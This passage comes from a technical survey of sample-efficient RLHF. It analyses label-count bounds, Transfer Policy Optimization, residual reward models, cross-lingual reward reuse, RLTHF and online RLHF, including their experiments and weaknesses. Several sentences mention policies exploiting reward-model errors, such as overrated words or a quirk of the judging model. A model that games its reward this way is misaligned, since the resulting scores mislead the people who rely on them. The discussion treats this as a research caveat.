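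The offline figure also isn't directly comparable with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for learning without a penalty, because $\varepsilon$ in Kim's comparison is an error in the parameters. If the error is measured by KL divergence, which is proportional to the value gap, their offline lower bound is $C/n$, which is consistent with the faster rate.

The proofs also assume that the best policy belongs to the class, that its features vary in every direction, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily each round, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from other benefits of fresh labels, such as correcting the scores of responses that the policy has recently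 started to produce.

The team also propose choosing some of the response pairs before training to cover all the feature directions. In theory, this removes the dependence on initial coverage and takes only two rounds.

### Two exponential factors

Most of these label counts contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The factor is $e^{2R}$ in Huang's bounds and $e^{B}$ in the two-stage method, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. It arises because, under the Bradley-Terry model, nearly everyone picks the same response when two responses differ greatly in reward, so each label gives little information about the size of the difference. Measuring a difference of 5 points to a given precision takes about 38 times as many labels as measuring a difference close to zero.

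This factor isn't always necessary. Suppose two responses differ by 10 points and nine others are spaced evenly between them. People could compare each response with the next, and the ten estimated differences would add up to an estimate of the full gap. For the same precision, this takes about 43 times fewer labels than comparing the two extremes directly. With steps of one point, the number of labels grows with the square of the range instead of exponentially.

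The saving in labels requires the two responses in each pair to be similar in quality. In Huang's theory, one response in every pair comes from the reference policy, so the gap in quality widens as the policy producing the other response improves. When both responses come from the current policy, as in on-policy DPO, their rewards will usually be closer.

The factor $e^{2R/\beta}$ in the coverage lemma has a different cause and is harder to avoid. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference policy gives the good response once in 22,000 samples. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives it half the time. The reference policy's value gap is only 0.07, but its coverage coefficient is about 5,500. A policy can therefore have a small value gap and very poor coverage, so the exponential doesn't just come from a loose bound in the proof.

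In this example, a learner sampling from the reference policy would need about 22,000 responses on average to see the good one once. Kim and colleagues cite similar worst-case results, in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. An exploration bonus like the one in KL-UCB could make the good response common much sooner, but only if the system can assign a bonus to a response it has almost never produced.

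### Whether the regularised optimum is the right target

All these results measure progress towards the policy with the highest regularised value, which is not the policy people would most prefer. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the optimal regularised policy gives A 41% of the time and B 59% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.70. A policy that always gives A has an average true reward of 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer its response to the regularised policy's 57% of the time.

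Huang and colleagues defend the regularised objective on practical grounds. Human preferences can be noisy and biased, and the penalty stops the policy from fitting them too closely. It also preserves variety in the responses and protects general knowledge that the model learned in pretraining. These are good reasons to keep $\beta$ above zero, but they don't determine its value, which strongly affects the number of labels needed.

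The fast rate offers no such saving to a developer who wants the highest true reward and uses the penalty only as a tool for learning. The regularised optimum's reward is within $\beta\log(1/p)$ of the highest possible, where $p$ is the reference probability of the best response. For this bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ has to be about $\varepsilon/\log(1/p)$. Substituting this into $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ gives $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon^2$, which has the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling as the slow rate. For response A, with $p=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 16,000 labels, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for the unpenalised rate.

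## Choosing which policy collects the human labels

A developer may have several source reward models without knowing which ones match human preferences. Huang and colleagues designed Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO) for this situation. Before each human comparison, TPO selects the policy that generates one of the two responses. The source reward models influence only this selection.

### From source reward models to source policies

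Suppose there are $W$ source reward models, $r^1,\dots,r^W$, whose scores all lie between 0 and $R$. The closed-form solution of the penalised objective turns each one into a *source policy*:

$$\pi_w(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r^w(x,y)/\beta}$$

The value gap of a source policy $\pi_w$, $\Delta(w)=J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_w)$, is unknown in advance because it depends on the true reward. The gap is also fixed, since collecting labels doesn't change $r^w$ and therefore doesn't improve the source policy. The smallest of these gaps is $\Delta_{\min}$.

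A developer can also use an existing language model as a reward model without training it further. Any language model $q$ is the optimal KL-regularized policy for the reward $\beta\log(q/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is whatever distribution the developer chooses as the starting point.

Ideally, TPO would sample from the policy that best covers $\pi^*$. It instead selects for the highest regularised value, which the coverage lemma links to coverage. But the policy with the highest value may not have the best coverage, as in the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$. If TPO could sample from both the reference policy and the policy trained on the faulty scores, it would eventually select the reference policy more often, even though that policy is slightly worse for collecting labels.

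### How TPO picks a policy

TPO divides training into blocks. In each block, a share $\alpha$ of the labels goes to an ordinary online method such as XPO, a variant of DPO with an added incentive to explore. For each remaining label, TPO estimates the value of every candidate policy and samples from the one with the highest estimate.

The candidates are the source policies and one more policy, trained on all the labels collected so far using RPO, the cautious offline method from the previous section. Unlike the source policies, this one improves as labels accumulate. Huang's team call sampling from it *self-transfer*.

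Each comparison sets a response from the selected policy against one from the reference policy. Labels carry information only about differences in reward, so a common opponent puts all the candidates on the same scale. TPO can then estimate how much each one gains over the reference policy. For a source policy the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi_w)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+16\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{L}{n_w}}$$

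Here $\hat r$ is the reward model that best fits all the labels, $n_w$ is the number of labels collected with $\pi_w$, and $L$ is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with the number of candidate policies, sources and rounds. The last term is a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the estimate optimistic (very likely to be above the true gain). A source with no labels has an infinite bonus, so TPO tries every source at least once.

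The bonus can depend on $n_w$ alone because the share of responses that $\pi_w$ generated is enough to bound its coverage coefficient by the pooled data. If $\pi_w$ generated a tenth of the responses, every response has at least a tenth of its $\pi_w$ probability under the pooled data, so the coefficient is at most 10, whatever the other policies generated.

TPO evaluates the distilled policy pessimistically, because the policy changes with every label and so can't be evaluated by counting. It computes an estimate using the unfavourable reward function that RPO found while training the policy, then subtracts a margin so that the result is very likely to be below the true gain. TPO therefore chooses the distilled policy only if this low estimate exceeds a high estimate for every source, in which case the distilled policy is almost certainly at least as good as the best source.

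The table gives a made-up example with two sources. The adjustments are $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is much smaller than the ones in the theory.

| Candidate | Estimated gain | Labels behind the estimate | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.30 | 400 | +0.05 | 0.35 |
| Source 2 | 0.20 | 25 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| Distilled policy | 0.38 | 425 | −0.05 | 0.33 |

TPO samples from source 2, which has the lowest estimated gain, because 25 labels are too few to rule it out. If the estimated gains stayed the same, source 1 would generate about 200 of the next 225 responses and source 2 about 25. The distilled policy would then take the lead. On their poster, Huang and colleagues reduce the method to a rule of thumb, which is to transfer from an expert until you can beat it.

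### Regret in two stages

The regret guarantee adds up three costs. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend only on $R$, regret after $t$ labels is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\alpha M t}\;+\;\sum_{\tau\le t}\min\Big\{\Delta_{\min},\,\frac{c_\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}}\Big\}\;+\;\min\Big\{\sqrt{Wt},\,\sum_{w}\frac{1}{\Delta(w)}\Big\}$$

The square root at the front is the regret of the ordinary online method, where $M$ measures the complexity of the policy class. The middle term is the gap of the best candidate at each step. That candidate is either the best source, with a gap of $\Delta_{\min}$, or the distilled policy, whose gap shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. The number $c_\tau$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{M}/\alpha$ and the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$ by all the responses so far. The last term is the regret from finding out which sources are good.

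Early in training, the benefit comes mostly from the sources. Up to about $W^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ labels, the regret from the transfer steps is at most of order $W\sqrt{t}$, while an online method without sources has a bound of order $\sqrt{Mt}$. The sources therefore improve the bound if $M$ is larger than $W^2$. With four sources, $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$ and $M=400$, the bounds after 1,600 labels are 160 with the sources and 800 without them, ignoring constants.

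Later, the regret from comparing sources stops growing, and the distilled policy replaces the best source. Once the pooled responses cover $\pi^*$ well, regret grows like $\sqrt{t}$, with no factor for the number of sources or the complexity of the policy class. The table shows where the bound changes form for four sources.

| Gap of the best source | Regret of order $\sqrt{Wt}$ until | Second stage begins | Second stage if $R=1$ and its factor is kept |
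|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 labels | 1,600 labels | 87,000 labels |
| 0.02 | 10,000 labels | 40,000 labels | 2.2 million labels |

A better source makes the first stage longer because the distilled policy needs more labels to overtake it. The figures come from the bound, and the algorithm itself may switch earlier or later. At the start of the second stage, $W\sqrt{t}$ equals $\Delta_{\min}t$, and the latter is the regret of using the best source from the beginning. Until then, the guarantee is no stronger than that of choosing the best source at the outset, but the developer doesn't need to know which source is best.

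The last column restores a factor of $e^{4R}$, about 55 at $R=1$, that Huang and colleagues leave out when they describe the stages. The $\sqrt{t}$ rate also needs coverage close to 1, and at small $\beta$ the coverage lemma guarantees this only after an extremely large number of labels. Until then, the middle term of the bound can grow by $\Delta_{\min}$ with every label.

Self-transfer doesn't depend on having sources. With $W=0$, it still improves the long-run bound for online RLHF from $\sqrt{Mt}$ to $\sqrt{t}$.

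### What a bad source costs

TPO stops sampling from a source once its bonus is too small to make up for its lower value. If a nearly perfect source is also available, a source with a gap of $\Delta(w)$ gets on the order of $1/\Delta(w)^2$ labels before this happens. Each label adds $\Delta(w)$ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\Delta(w)$. For example, a source with a gap of 0.5 gets about four labels and adds about 2 to the regret, while a source with a gap of 0.1 gets about 100 labels and adds about 10. The worse source adds less regret in total because TPO rejects it after far fewer labels, even though each label adds more.

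A bad source of responses doesn't change the best policy that training can reach, because RPO trains the final policy only on people's choices. If half of the labels go to a source whose responses the best policy would never give, the other half still cover the best policy as before, so the coverage coefficient of the whole dataset at most doubles. The developer then needs more labels to reach the same guarantee.

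This approach fails if none of the candidate policies produces a certain kind of good response. Self-transfer doesn't help, because the distilled policy learns from the same labels. Labelers would then see such a response only if the reference policy happened to generate it or the ordinary online method found it.

### How much ordinary exploration remains

Huang's team set $\alpha=e^{-R/\beta}$ to get the bound without a complexity factor. Bounded rewards keep the complexity measure $M$ for XPO at or below $e^{R/\beta}$, so $\alpha M$ is at most 1. The factor $M$ disappears from the first term of the bound because the algorithm almost never uses the ordinary online method.

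At $R/\beta=2$, about one label in seven goes to ordinary online learning. The share falls to one in 148 at $R/\beta=5$ and one in 22,000 at $R/\beta=10$, which is the ratio when, for example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$. At that ratio, a project with 10,000 labels would on average use less than one of them for ordinary online learning.

When the pooled responses cover $\pi^*$ poorly, the proof uses this exploration to limit the distilled policy's gap to about $\sqrt{M}/(\alpha\sqrt{\tau})$. At $R/\beta=10$, even with $M=1$, this bound falls below 0.1 only after nearly 50 billion labels. So at any realistic scale, TPO depends on at least one source, or the distilled policy itself, producing most of what the best policy would.

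The preprint advises developers to prefer a larger $\alpha$ if they have more reason to believe that one of the sources is close to the true reward. This looks like a mistake, because $\alpha$ is the share of labels that the algorithm collects without using the sources. A developer who trusts a source should therefore make $\alpha$ smaller, and make it larger only when all the sources are doubtful. The same passage suggests lowering $\alpha$ towards zero late in training, which does fit the algorithm, because by then the distilled policy should be better than anything the online method would try.

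### What the guarantee assumes

The theory assumes *realisability*, which means the best policy is in the class of policies the algorithm searches. A finite language model is unlikely to meet this condition exactly. If the best policy is outside the class, the distilled policy doesn't converge to it, and a source policy could remain better than anything the algorithm learns.

TPO also requires $R$, the range of the true reward, to discard policies that can't be optimal and to set the bonuses. The algorithm may discard the best policy if the developer sets $R$ too low, while too high a value makes the bonuses very large. At $R=1$ the bonus is $118\sqrt{L/n_w}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes at least $1.4L$ million labels from a single source. At $R=3$ it takes about $4L$ billion.

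Even $R=3$ is a modest range, since it means people never prefer the best possible response to the worst more than 95% of the time. With the published constants, TPO would keep trying all its sources about equally throughout any real project.

The computation is just as impractical, because TPO has to solve several optimisation problems over whole classes of policies and reward functions each time it selects a policy. The theory is more useful as an argument about which policies to sample from than as an algorithm to run.

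### Choosing by win rate

For practical use, Huang and colleagues replace policy values with win rates. The win rate of one policy over another is the chance that a person prefers the first policy's response when both answer the same prompt. A developer can estimate it directly from labels, without using a reward model or calculating KL divergence.

The practical version works in rounds, like iterated RLHF. It keeps a single learning policy, which starts as the reference policy. For each prompt, it samples from one of the sources or from the learning policy, whichever has the highest estimated win rate against the current learning policy. The learning policy has a win rate of 50% against itself, so in principle a source has to beat 50% to be chosen. At the end of each round, DPO or a similar method updates the learning policy on the labels. As the learning policy improves, the sources win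 less often, and eventually the method stops sampling from them.

The win rates are unknown at the start, so choosing a source is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which the algorithm has to try each source to learn how often it wins. The algorithm uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each source's observed win rate and picks the source with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a source is tried more often. In the experiment, it is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials, and a source needs a total of at least 55% to be chosen. A source with a true win rate of 50% therefore drops out after about 400 trials, instead of the millions that the theoretical bonuses would require.

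The link between win rate and coverage is weak. The paper proves that a policy which almost always loses to a near-optimal policy must cover the best policy badly. If a policy wins 1% of the time against the best policy, the paper's formula gives a coverage coefficient of at least 2.7. A low win rate is therefore a reason to reject a policy, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee good coverage.

Policies that win almost every time also have poor coverage, because they can beat the regularised optimum only by moving much further from the reference policy than the penalty justifies. According to the theory, the algorithm should reject these policies too. Huang's team deliberately keep them because they expect such policies to cover high-reward responses well, and they acknowledge this gap between theory and practice.

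The algorithm also selects a whole policy rather than choosing one for each prompt. If one source is good on sports articles and another on politics, it compares only their average win rates. The paper suggests prompt-by-prompt selection as future work.

*LASeR* (2024) also uses a multi-armed bandit to select among reward models, but Huang and colleagues describe the goal of that line of work as aligning the policy with the selected models. Its bandit therefore chooses the objective for training the policy, rather than a guide for collecting human labels.

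### The summarisation experiment

Huang's team tested the practical version on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. The policy was T5-small, a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters. A reward model based on Llama 3 8B replaced the human labeller.

The four sources were ROUGE, BERTScore and the log-probabilities from two larger models, T5-base (250 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million). ROUGE and BERTScore had the advantage of a human-written summary for every training article, which is rarely available in RLHF.

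Training a separate policy for each source would have taken a lot of compute, so the experiment approximated it by selecting from one policy's summaries. For each article, the learning policy wrote 36 summaries. The chosen source ranked 32 of them and kept the top four. The gold reward model then scored those four and the four unranked summaries, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst of the eight. The source got credit for a win if the best summary was one of the four it had kept. Each of the three rounds used 10,000 articles.

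This procedure differs from the theory in ways that probably make it safer. Keeping four summaries out of 32 makes any given summary at most eight times as likely as under the learning policy, so a source cannot give the labeller large amounts of strange text or introduce a kind of summary that the policy almost never writes. The "source policy" also improves along with the learning policy, whereas in the theory its gap is fixed. Both summaries in a training pair come from the learning policy, with or without selection, so summaries are no longer all compared with the reference policy's.

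The team found that this worked better than training on summaries that T5-base and T5-large generated themselves. They suspect that the learning policy would rarely have produced those summaries, and that this mismatch made learning harder. If so, a larger model may be more useful for choosing among a small model's responses than for supplying its own.

They compared TPO with three alternatives: no source, ROUGE for every article, and T5-large for every article. Of the four sources, ROUGE led to policies with the lowest true reward and T5-large to those with the highest. The table shows how often the gold reward model scored the TPO policy's summary higher than the alternative's, averaged over three random seeds, with 95% intervals. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses in a pair instead of pushing them further and further apart.

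| Training method | Round | Against no source | Against always ROUGE | Against always T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2% | 53.1 ± 1.1% | 49.5 ± 0.9% |
| DPO | 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6% | 54.5 ± 1.3% | 49.1 ± 0.4% |
| DPO | 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2% | 53.3 ± 1.5% | 50.6 ± 0.3% |
| IPO | 1 | 52.3 ± 1.0% | 50.4 ± 1.6% | 49.9 ± 0.4% |
| IPO | 2 | 55.2 ± 1.4% | 52.3 ± 0.3% | 50.1 ± 0.3% |
| IPO | 3 | 55.3 ± 1.1% | 51.8 ± 0.5% | 50.3 ± 0.5% |
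| XPO | 1 | 52.3 ± 1.1% | 53.4 ± 0.8% | 50.2 ± 0.3% |
| XPO | 2 | 51.6 ± 1.3% | 54.7 ± 1.6% | 49.1 ± 1.3% |
| XPO | 3 | 52.2 ± 1.6% | 53.8 ± 2.9% | 49.2 ± 1.1% |

The evidence that sources help is fairly consistent, but the advantage is small. TPO beat training without sources in every round with all three training methods. After three rounds, the labeller preferred the TPO summary in 52% to 55% of cases.

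The comparison with T5-large shows how much TPO loses by not knowing the best source in advance. With DPO, TPO was slightly behind in the first two rounds, as expected while it was still trying the other sources. In the third round it went back to sampling mostly from the learning policy, and its win rate rose to 50.6%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that TPO can do better than always using the best source, because it stops using that source once it is no longer useful.

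The evidence for that claim is weak. With IPO the final result was close to a tie, and with XPO the TPO policy was behind. The interval of ±0.3 points is also suspiciously narrow, because each win rate comes from 10,000 test articles, which would normally give a margin of about one point for a single seed and 0.6 for an average of three. The results do support the claim that TPO came within about a point of the best source without prior information about which source that was.

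ROUGE, the worst source, seems to have done little harm. With DPO, TPO's final lead over ROUGE alone was about the same as its lead over no source. With IPO, the lead over ROUGE was the smaller of the two, which suggests that even ROUGE was better than no source. With XPO, the lead over ROUGE was slightly larger. These comparisons are indirect, but they fit the argument that a bad source mostly wastes labels. The design also limited the harm, because ROUGE never influenced four of the eight summaries that the labeller scored.

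Huang and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that their method can use flawed reward models to reduce the need for human feedback. The experiment doesn't measure such a reduction, because it trains every method on the same number of articles and then measures how good the resulting policies are, not how many labels each method needs to reach a given quality.

The labels in the experiment would also be expensive to collect from people. Finding the best and worst of eight summaries by comparing pairs takes ten comparisons, even if the person is perfectly consistent. Three rounds of 10,000 articles would need 300,000 comparisons, which would cost about $90,000 at the price that Dubois and colleagues paid. With one comparison per article and realistic disagreement between labellers, the algorithm would get much noisier information about which source was winning and would take far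 longer to detect a difference of a few points between two sources.

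## Combining an imperfect reward model with fresh human labels

TPO uses old reward models only to choose which policy generates the responses, so their errors never enter the objective. A developer can also use an old reward model more directly, by keeping some of its judgements and collecting human labels to correct the rest. Which errors the labels can remove depends on how the developer combines them with the model's judgements.

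### Starting from an old model's weights

The simplest approach is to continue training the old reward model on new comparisons. This training doesn't penalize changes to the old scores, so enough labels can in principle correct any error, as long as the network can represent the correct scores. But people label only some kinds of response. Scores for other kinds change only as a side effect, so old errors can remain and correct scores can become less accurate.

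Continuing to train a pretrained reward model on new labels can fail badly. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) pretrained a reward model to recognise robot behaviour that resembled expert demonstrations, then trained it further on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. A simulated robot arm trained with this reward model pressed a button in only 20% of attempts. When they froze the pretrained model and learned a separate correction, the arm succeeded every time.

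They blame the change of loss function. The model was trained first to match demonstrations and then to predict choices, and at the switch its gradient fell almost to zero, so it stopped learning. The result is therefore weak evidence against reusing weights when the loss stays the same. Asghari and colleagues continue training from the previous weights after every batch of labels, always with the Bradley-Terry loss, and this works much better than offline RLHF.

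### Keeping the old score and learning a correction

The correction that Cao's team learned is called a *residual*. They leave the old score $r^0$ unchanged and add a new network's output to it:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r^0(x,y)+r'(x,y)$$

Training fits only the correction $r'$ to the labels, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the sum $r^0 + r'$. The method comes from treating the old score $r^0$ as a first guess at the true reward. If the true reward is normally distributed around $r^0$ with variance $s^2$, the most probable reward given the labels minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus $(r')^2/(2s^2)$. Where the labels provide no evidence, this penalty pulls the correction towards zero, leaving the old score in place.

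In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a function that keeps the residual between −1 and 1. This cap makes some errors permanent. In the three-response example, the reward model correctly scores A at 1 but scores C at 2 instead of 0. A residual of nearly +1 on A and B and nearly −1 on C restores the correct differences. If C's score were 3 instead of 2, the residual could at best make A and C's scores equal, however many people chose A.

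To avoid this, the team scales down the old scores when their standard deviation is much larger than the residual's range. But large errors can have little effect on the standard deviation if they are rare. If a reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by ten points and scores all the others equally, its standard deviation is only 0.1. The rescaling would not shrink that error, and the residual could not correct it.

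For a language model, the closed-form solution gives another way to learn a residual. Maximising $r^0+r'$ with a KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the same policy as maximising $r'$ alone with a penalty towards the source policy $\pi_0$, which was already trained on the old score. DPO with $\pi_0$ as its reference policy therefore learns a correction to the old score without computing that score. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to $\pi_0$, including its errors.

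The robot experiments suggest that even a crude old score can save many labels. In most of them, a program supplied the labels by choosing between stretches of behaviour according to a hidden true reward. The old scores were hand-written rules (such as the distance from the arm to the object), rewards written by GPT-5, or rewards learned from demonstrations. In a test on two tasks, training on the old score alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 100%. With 5 comparisons per session instead of 50, the success rate fell below 60% for the standard method, which uses no old score, but stayed at 85% or more for the versions with hand-written or GPT-5 rewards.

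The old score also helped when labels were wrong. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, the button-pressing arm succeeded in 16% of attempts without an old score and 99% with the hand-written one. With 15% flipped, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%. The residual depends on the labels to correct the old score, so a high enough error rate harms both methods.

An entirely wrong old score can still be easy to correct. Cao's team reversed the sign of the hand-written rule, and the arm still learned to press the button every time. The residual network receives the old score as an input, so it can learn that lower scores are better. The network also corrected for the reversed rule on a second task, but learning took longer than with no old score.

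A reward that GPT-5 wrote for a simulated walking robot caused a similar delay. The robot could earn up to one point for speed and one for standing upright at the right height, so it earned half the maximum by standing still. The residual had to cancel that incentive before the robot could learn to walk.

The method also learned faster than the standard one in a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons. The interface showed each clip's true reward as a hint, so the volunteers may have been more consistent than ordinary labellers.

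### Reusing a reward model in another language

Without new labels, the residual is zero and the old score is the whole objective. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this across languages in *Reuse Your Rewards*, training a reward model on human judgements in one language and using it unchanged to improve a policy in another. This relies on a base model that already understands both languages.

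The experiments covered summarisation in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three, using best-of-N sampling for both tasks and also reinforcement learning for summarisation. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's response to the original model's more than 70% of the time. Reusing a reward model from another language also did slightly better than translating the labelled data and training a new reward model on it. When a language model judged best-of-N summaries, the average win rates over the 30 pairs of different languages were 58.8% for reuse and 57.5% for translation.

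More surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to overrate particular words in its training language. A policy that writes in the same language can exploit this error, but a policy that writes in Spanish rarely uses the words that an English reward model overrates, so the error does little harm.

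Their direct evidence for this is thin. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in each reward model's scores on text in its own language, only slightly more than the 63% they explained on text in another language.

Changing the language would not protect against errors that don't depend on particular words, such as a preference for long or flattering responses. It can also add errors where people in two cultures want different answers. Without labels in the new language, training would not correct either kind of error.

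### Letting a model label most pairs

A developer can also divide the labelling between an AI model and people. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of responses in a dataset, then looked for the labels most likely to be wrong. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and, for each pair, subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A gap near zero or below it means the label conflicts with that pattern or the reward model had learned no pattern that applies to the pair.

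The method keeps the labels with large positive gaps and automatically reverses those with the most negative gaps. People label other pairs, starting with those that have the next most negative gaps, where the reward model's scores are less decisive. The next reward model trains on the labels considered reliable and on several copies of each human label. The copies keep the far more numerous GPT-4o labels from outweighing the human ones. The process then repeats.

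On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, GPT-4o matched the human label on 74.7% of pairs. With people labelling 6% of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. Targeted selection improved accuracy more than sending the same number of pairs to people at random. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as high on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as high on TL;DR.

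The improvement also depended on copying the human labels and discarding doubtful GPT-4o labels. In a smaller test by Xu and colleagues on HH-RLHF, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Without these two steps, the same amount of human labelling gave 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels.

These accuracies seem too high for ordinary human choices. Wu and colleagues cite a 63% rate of agreement between people in the study that released HH-RLHF. If two interchangeable labellers agree only 63% of the time, no model can predict one labeller's choices more than about 76% of the time. The labels in this experiment were therefore probably much more consistent than a typical person's, which would make GPT-4o's mistakes easier to find.

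Policies trained by DPO on the corrected labels beat a baseline in 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, compared with 55.7% for policies trained on all the human labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. Xu's team think their method did better because it removed noisy labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses, so the difference could also reflect a preference the two language models share.

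As in AERO, people rarely review consistent mistakes, because the reward model learns them as part of GPT-4o's pattern and gives those pairs large positive gaps. People check some of the trusted labels at the start, but fewer than one pair in a thousand, which is too few to reveal much beyond a serious misunderstanding of the task. Conversely, automatic reversal can overturn a correct label on an unusual pair.

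### When cheap labels cost more than they save

A simple calculation shows when a consistent mistake in a model's labels outweighs the money they save. Suppose a reward depends on 100 features of a response and most choices are close. After $n$ labels, the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences is about $4\times100/n$. Human labels cost 30 cents each, as they did for Dubois and colleagues, and we assume the model's labels cost one cent each. The model overrates the longer response in every pair by $b$ points, which adds $b^2$ to the mean squared error no matter how many labels it supplies.

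| Budget | Error with human labels only | Error with model labels only, before bias | Bias above which human labels are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.62 points |
| $3,000 | 0.040 | 0.0013 | 0.20 points |
| $30,000 | 0.0040 | 0.00013 | 0.06 points |

A reward model with a half-point bias toward longer responses picks the longer of two equally good responses 62% of the time. With $300, its labels are still the better purchase, because 1,000 human labels are too few to learn 100 features, but with $3,000, human labels are better. A larger budget reduces random error but not the model's bias, so a bias that hardly matters in a small project can be the main source of error in a large one.

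Splitting the budget between model labels and human labels can work better than spending it all on one kind. Suppose the developer spends $150 on 15,000 model labels and $150 on 500 human labels, and uses the human labels only to estimate how many points the model adds for length. The total error is then about 0.035, compared with 0.26 for model labels alone and 0.40 for human labels alone.

This works because the bias follows one simple rule that the developer already suspects. If the bias were spread over all 100 features without a pattern, using the 500 human labels to correct every feature would add an error of about 0.8, more than the 0.25 from the bias itself. The same reasoning may explain why a reversed reward was easy to correct in the robot experiments.

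### Updating the reward model with every batch

Asghari and colleagues build their reward model during training instead of starting with an old one. The model is imperfect throughout. They use it both to choose pairs for labelling and to supply the policy's objective, but they correct it with new labels after every batch.

The policy is the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model. Training uses 200,000 different prompts. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, choosing each token at random from its five most likely options so that the responses vary. The algorithm then selects two of the sixteen for the simulated Gemini labeller to compare.

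The algorithm selects the pair using the hundred variants of the reward model from the example about the water in vegetables. Each variant is a small network added to the main one, and it estimates the probability that one response would beat the other. The algorithm picks the pair for which these estimates have the highest variance. If all the variants estimate 50%, the variance is zero, and the label is random and provides no useful information. If half estimate 10% and half estimate 90%, the variance is high, and the label will show which half is wrong.

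These 100 networks start from different random weights and train on the same labels, so their predictions converge where the labels are informative. They add less than 5% to the total number of parameters because they all take the same internal representation of the text as input. But if that representation omits something important about a response, none of the networks can account for it, and they may all make the same wrong prediction. Asghari's team list deeper modelling of uncertainty as future work.

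The labels train the reward model, and the reward model then trains the policy. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the signal for $y$ is

$$\hat P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $\hat P$ is the main reward model's estimate that the labeller would prefer $y$. A positive signal makes $y$ more likely and a negative signal makes it less likely. With $\epsilon=0$, a response with a 73% chance of winning gets +0.23 and its opponent gets −0.23. The algorithm applies this rule to the labelled pair and to the responses with the highest and lowest scores among the sixteen. It then does the same for 64 further prompts that nobody labels.

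The small positive number $\epsilon$ is the *affirmative nudge*. Without it, the win rate rises for a time and then collapses, which Asghari's team call "tanking". Stopping before the collapse or using a lower learning rate avoids it, but both give a worse final policy. With the nudge, the policy keeps improving at the original learning rate.

The paper does not derive why the nudge works. If the policy sampled responses from its full distribution and trained on all of them equally, adding a constant to every signal, as the nudge does, would have no effect on average. It has an effect here because the algorithm samples only from the five most likely tokens and trains mostly on the best and worst responses. One possible explanation is that lowering the probability of a poor response makes everything else more likely, including text that the policy never samples and the reward model never scores.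 The nudge would counteract this by raising the probability of the sampled text. Since changing the update rule was enough to prevent the collapse, errors in the reward model are unlikely to be the whole cause.

The full method produced the tenfold saving in labels over offline RLHF. The team also tried training the policy directly on the labels without a reward model, as online DPO does. Their best version of this approach did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF with a reward model. The gap probably exists because a reward model lets the policy learn from responses that nobody labelled. This result applies only to the versions they tried.

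The projected thousandfold saving depends on a formula for the win rate after $n$ labels,

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately to each method. At a million labels for the online method, the fitted curves imply that offline RLHF would need a billion to match it. The offline experiments stop at about 200,000, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that every method approaches a 100% win rate with enough labels. If offline RLHF levels off earlier, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would have no meaning.

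The measured tenfold saving is more reliable, but it depends on the simulated labeller, a Gemini reward model that also scored the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit a quirk of that model would therefore appear to have improved.

### Exploration bonuses

Choosing the most informative of sixteen responses can't help if none of them is the right kind. Exploration bonuses are meant to change which responses the policy generates. Like KL-UCB, they follow the principle of optimism, treating poorly understood responses as better than currently estimated until labels show otherwise. Several practical methods use a bonus that takes less computation than KL-UCB's.

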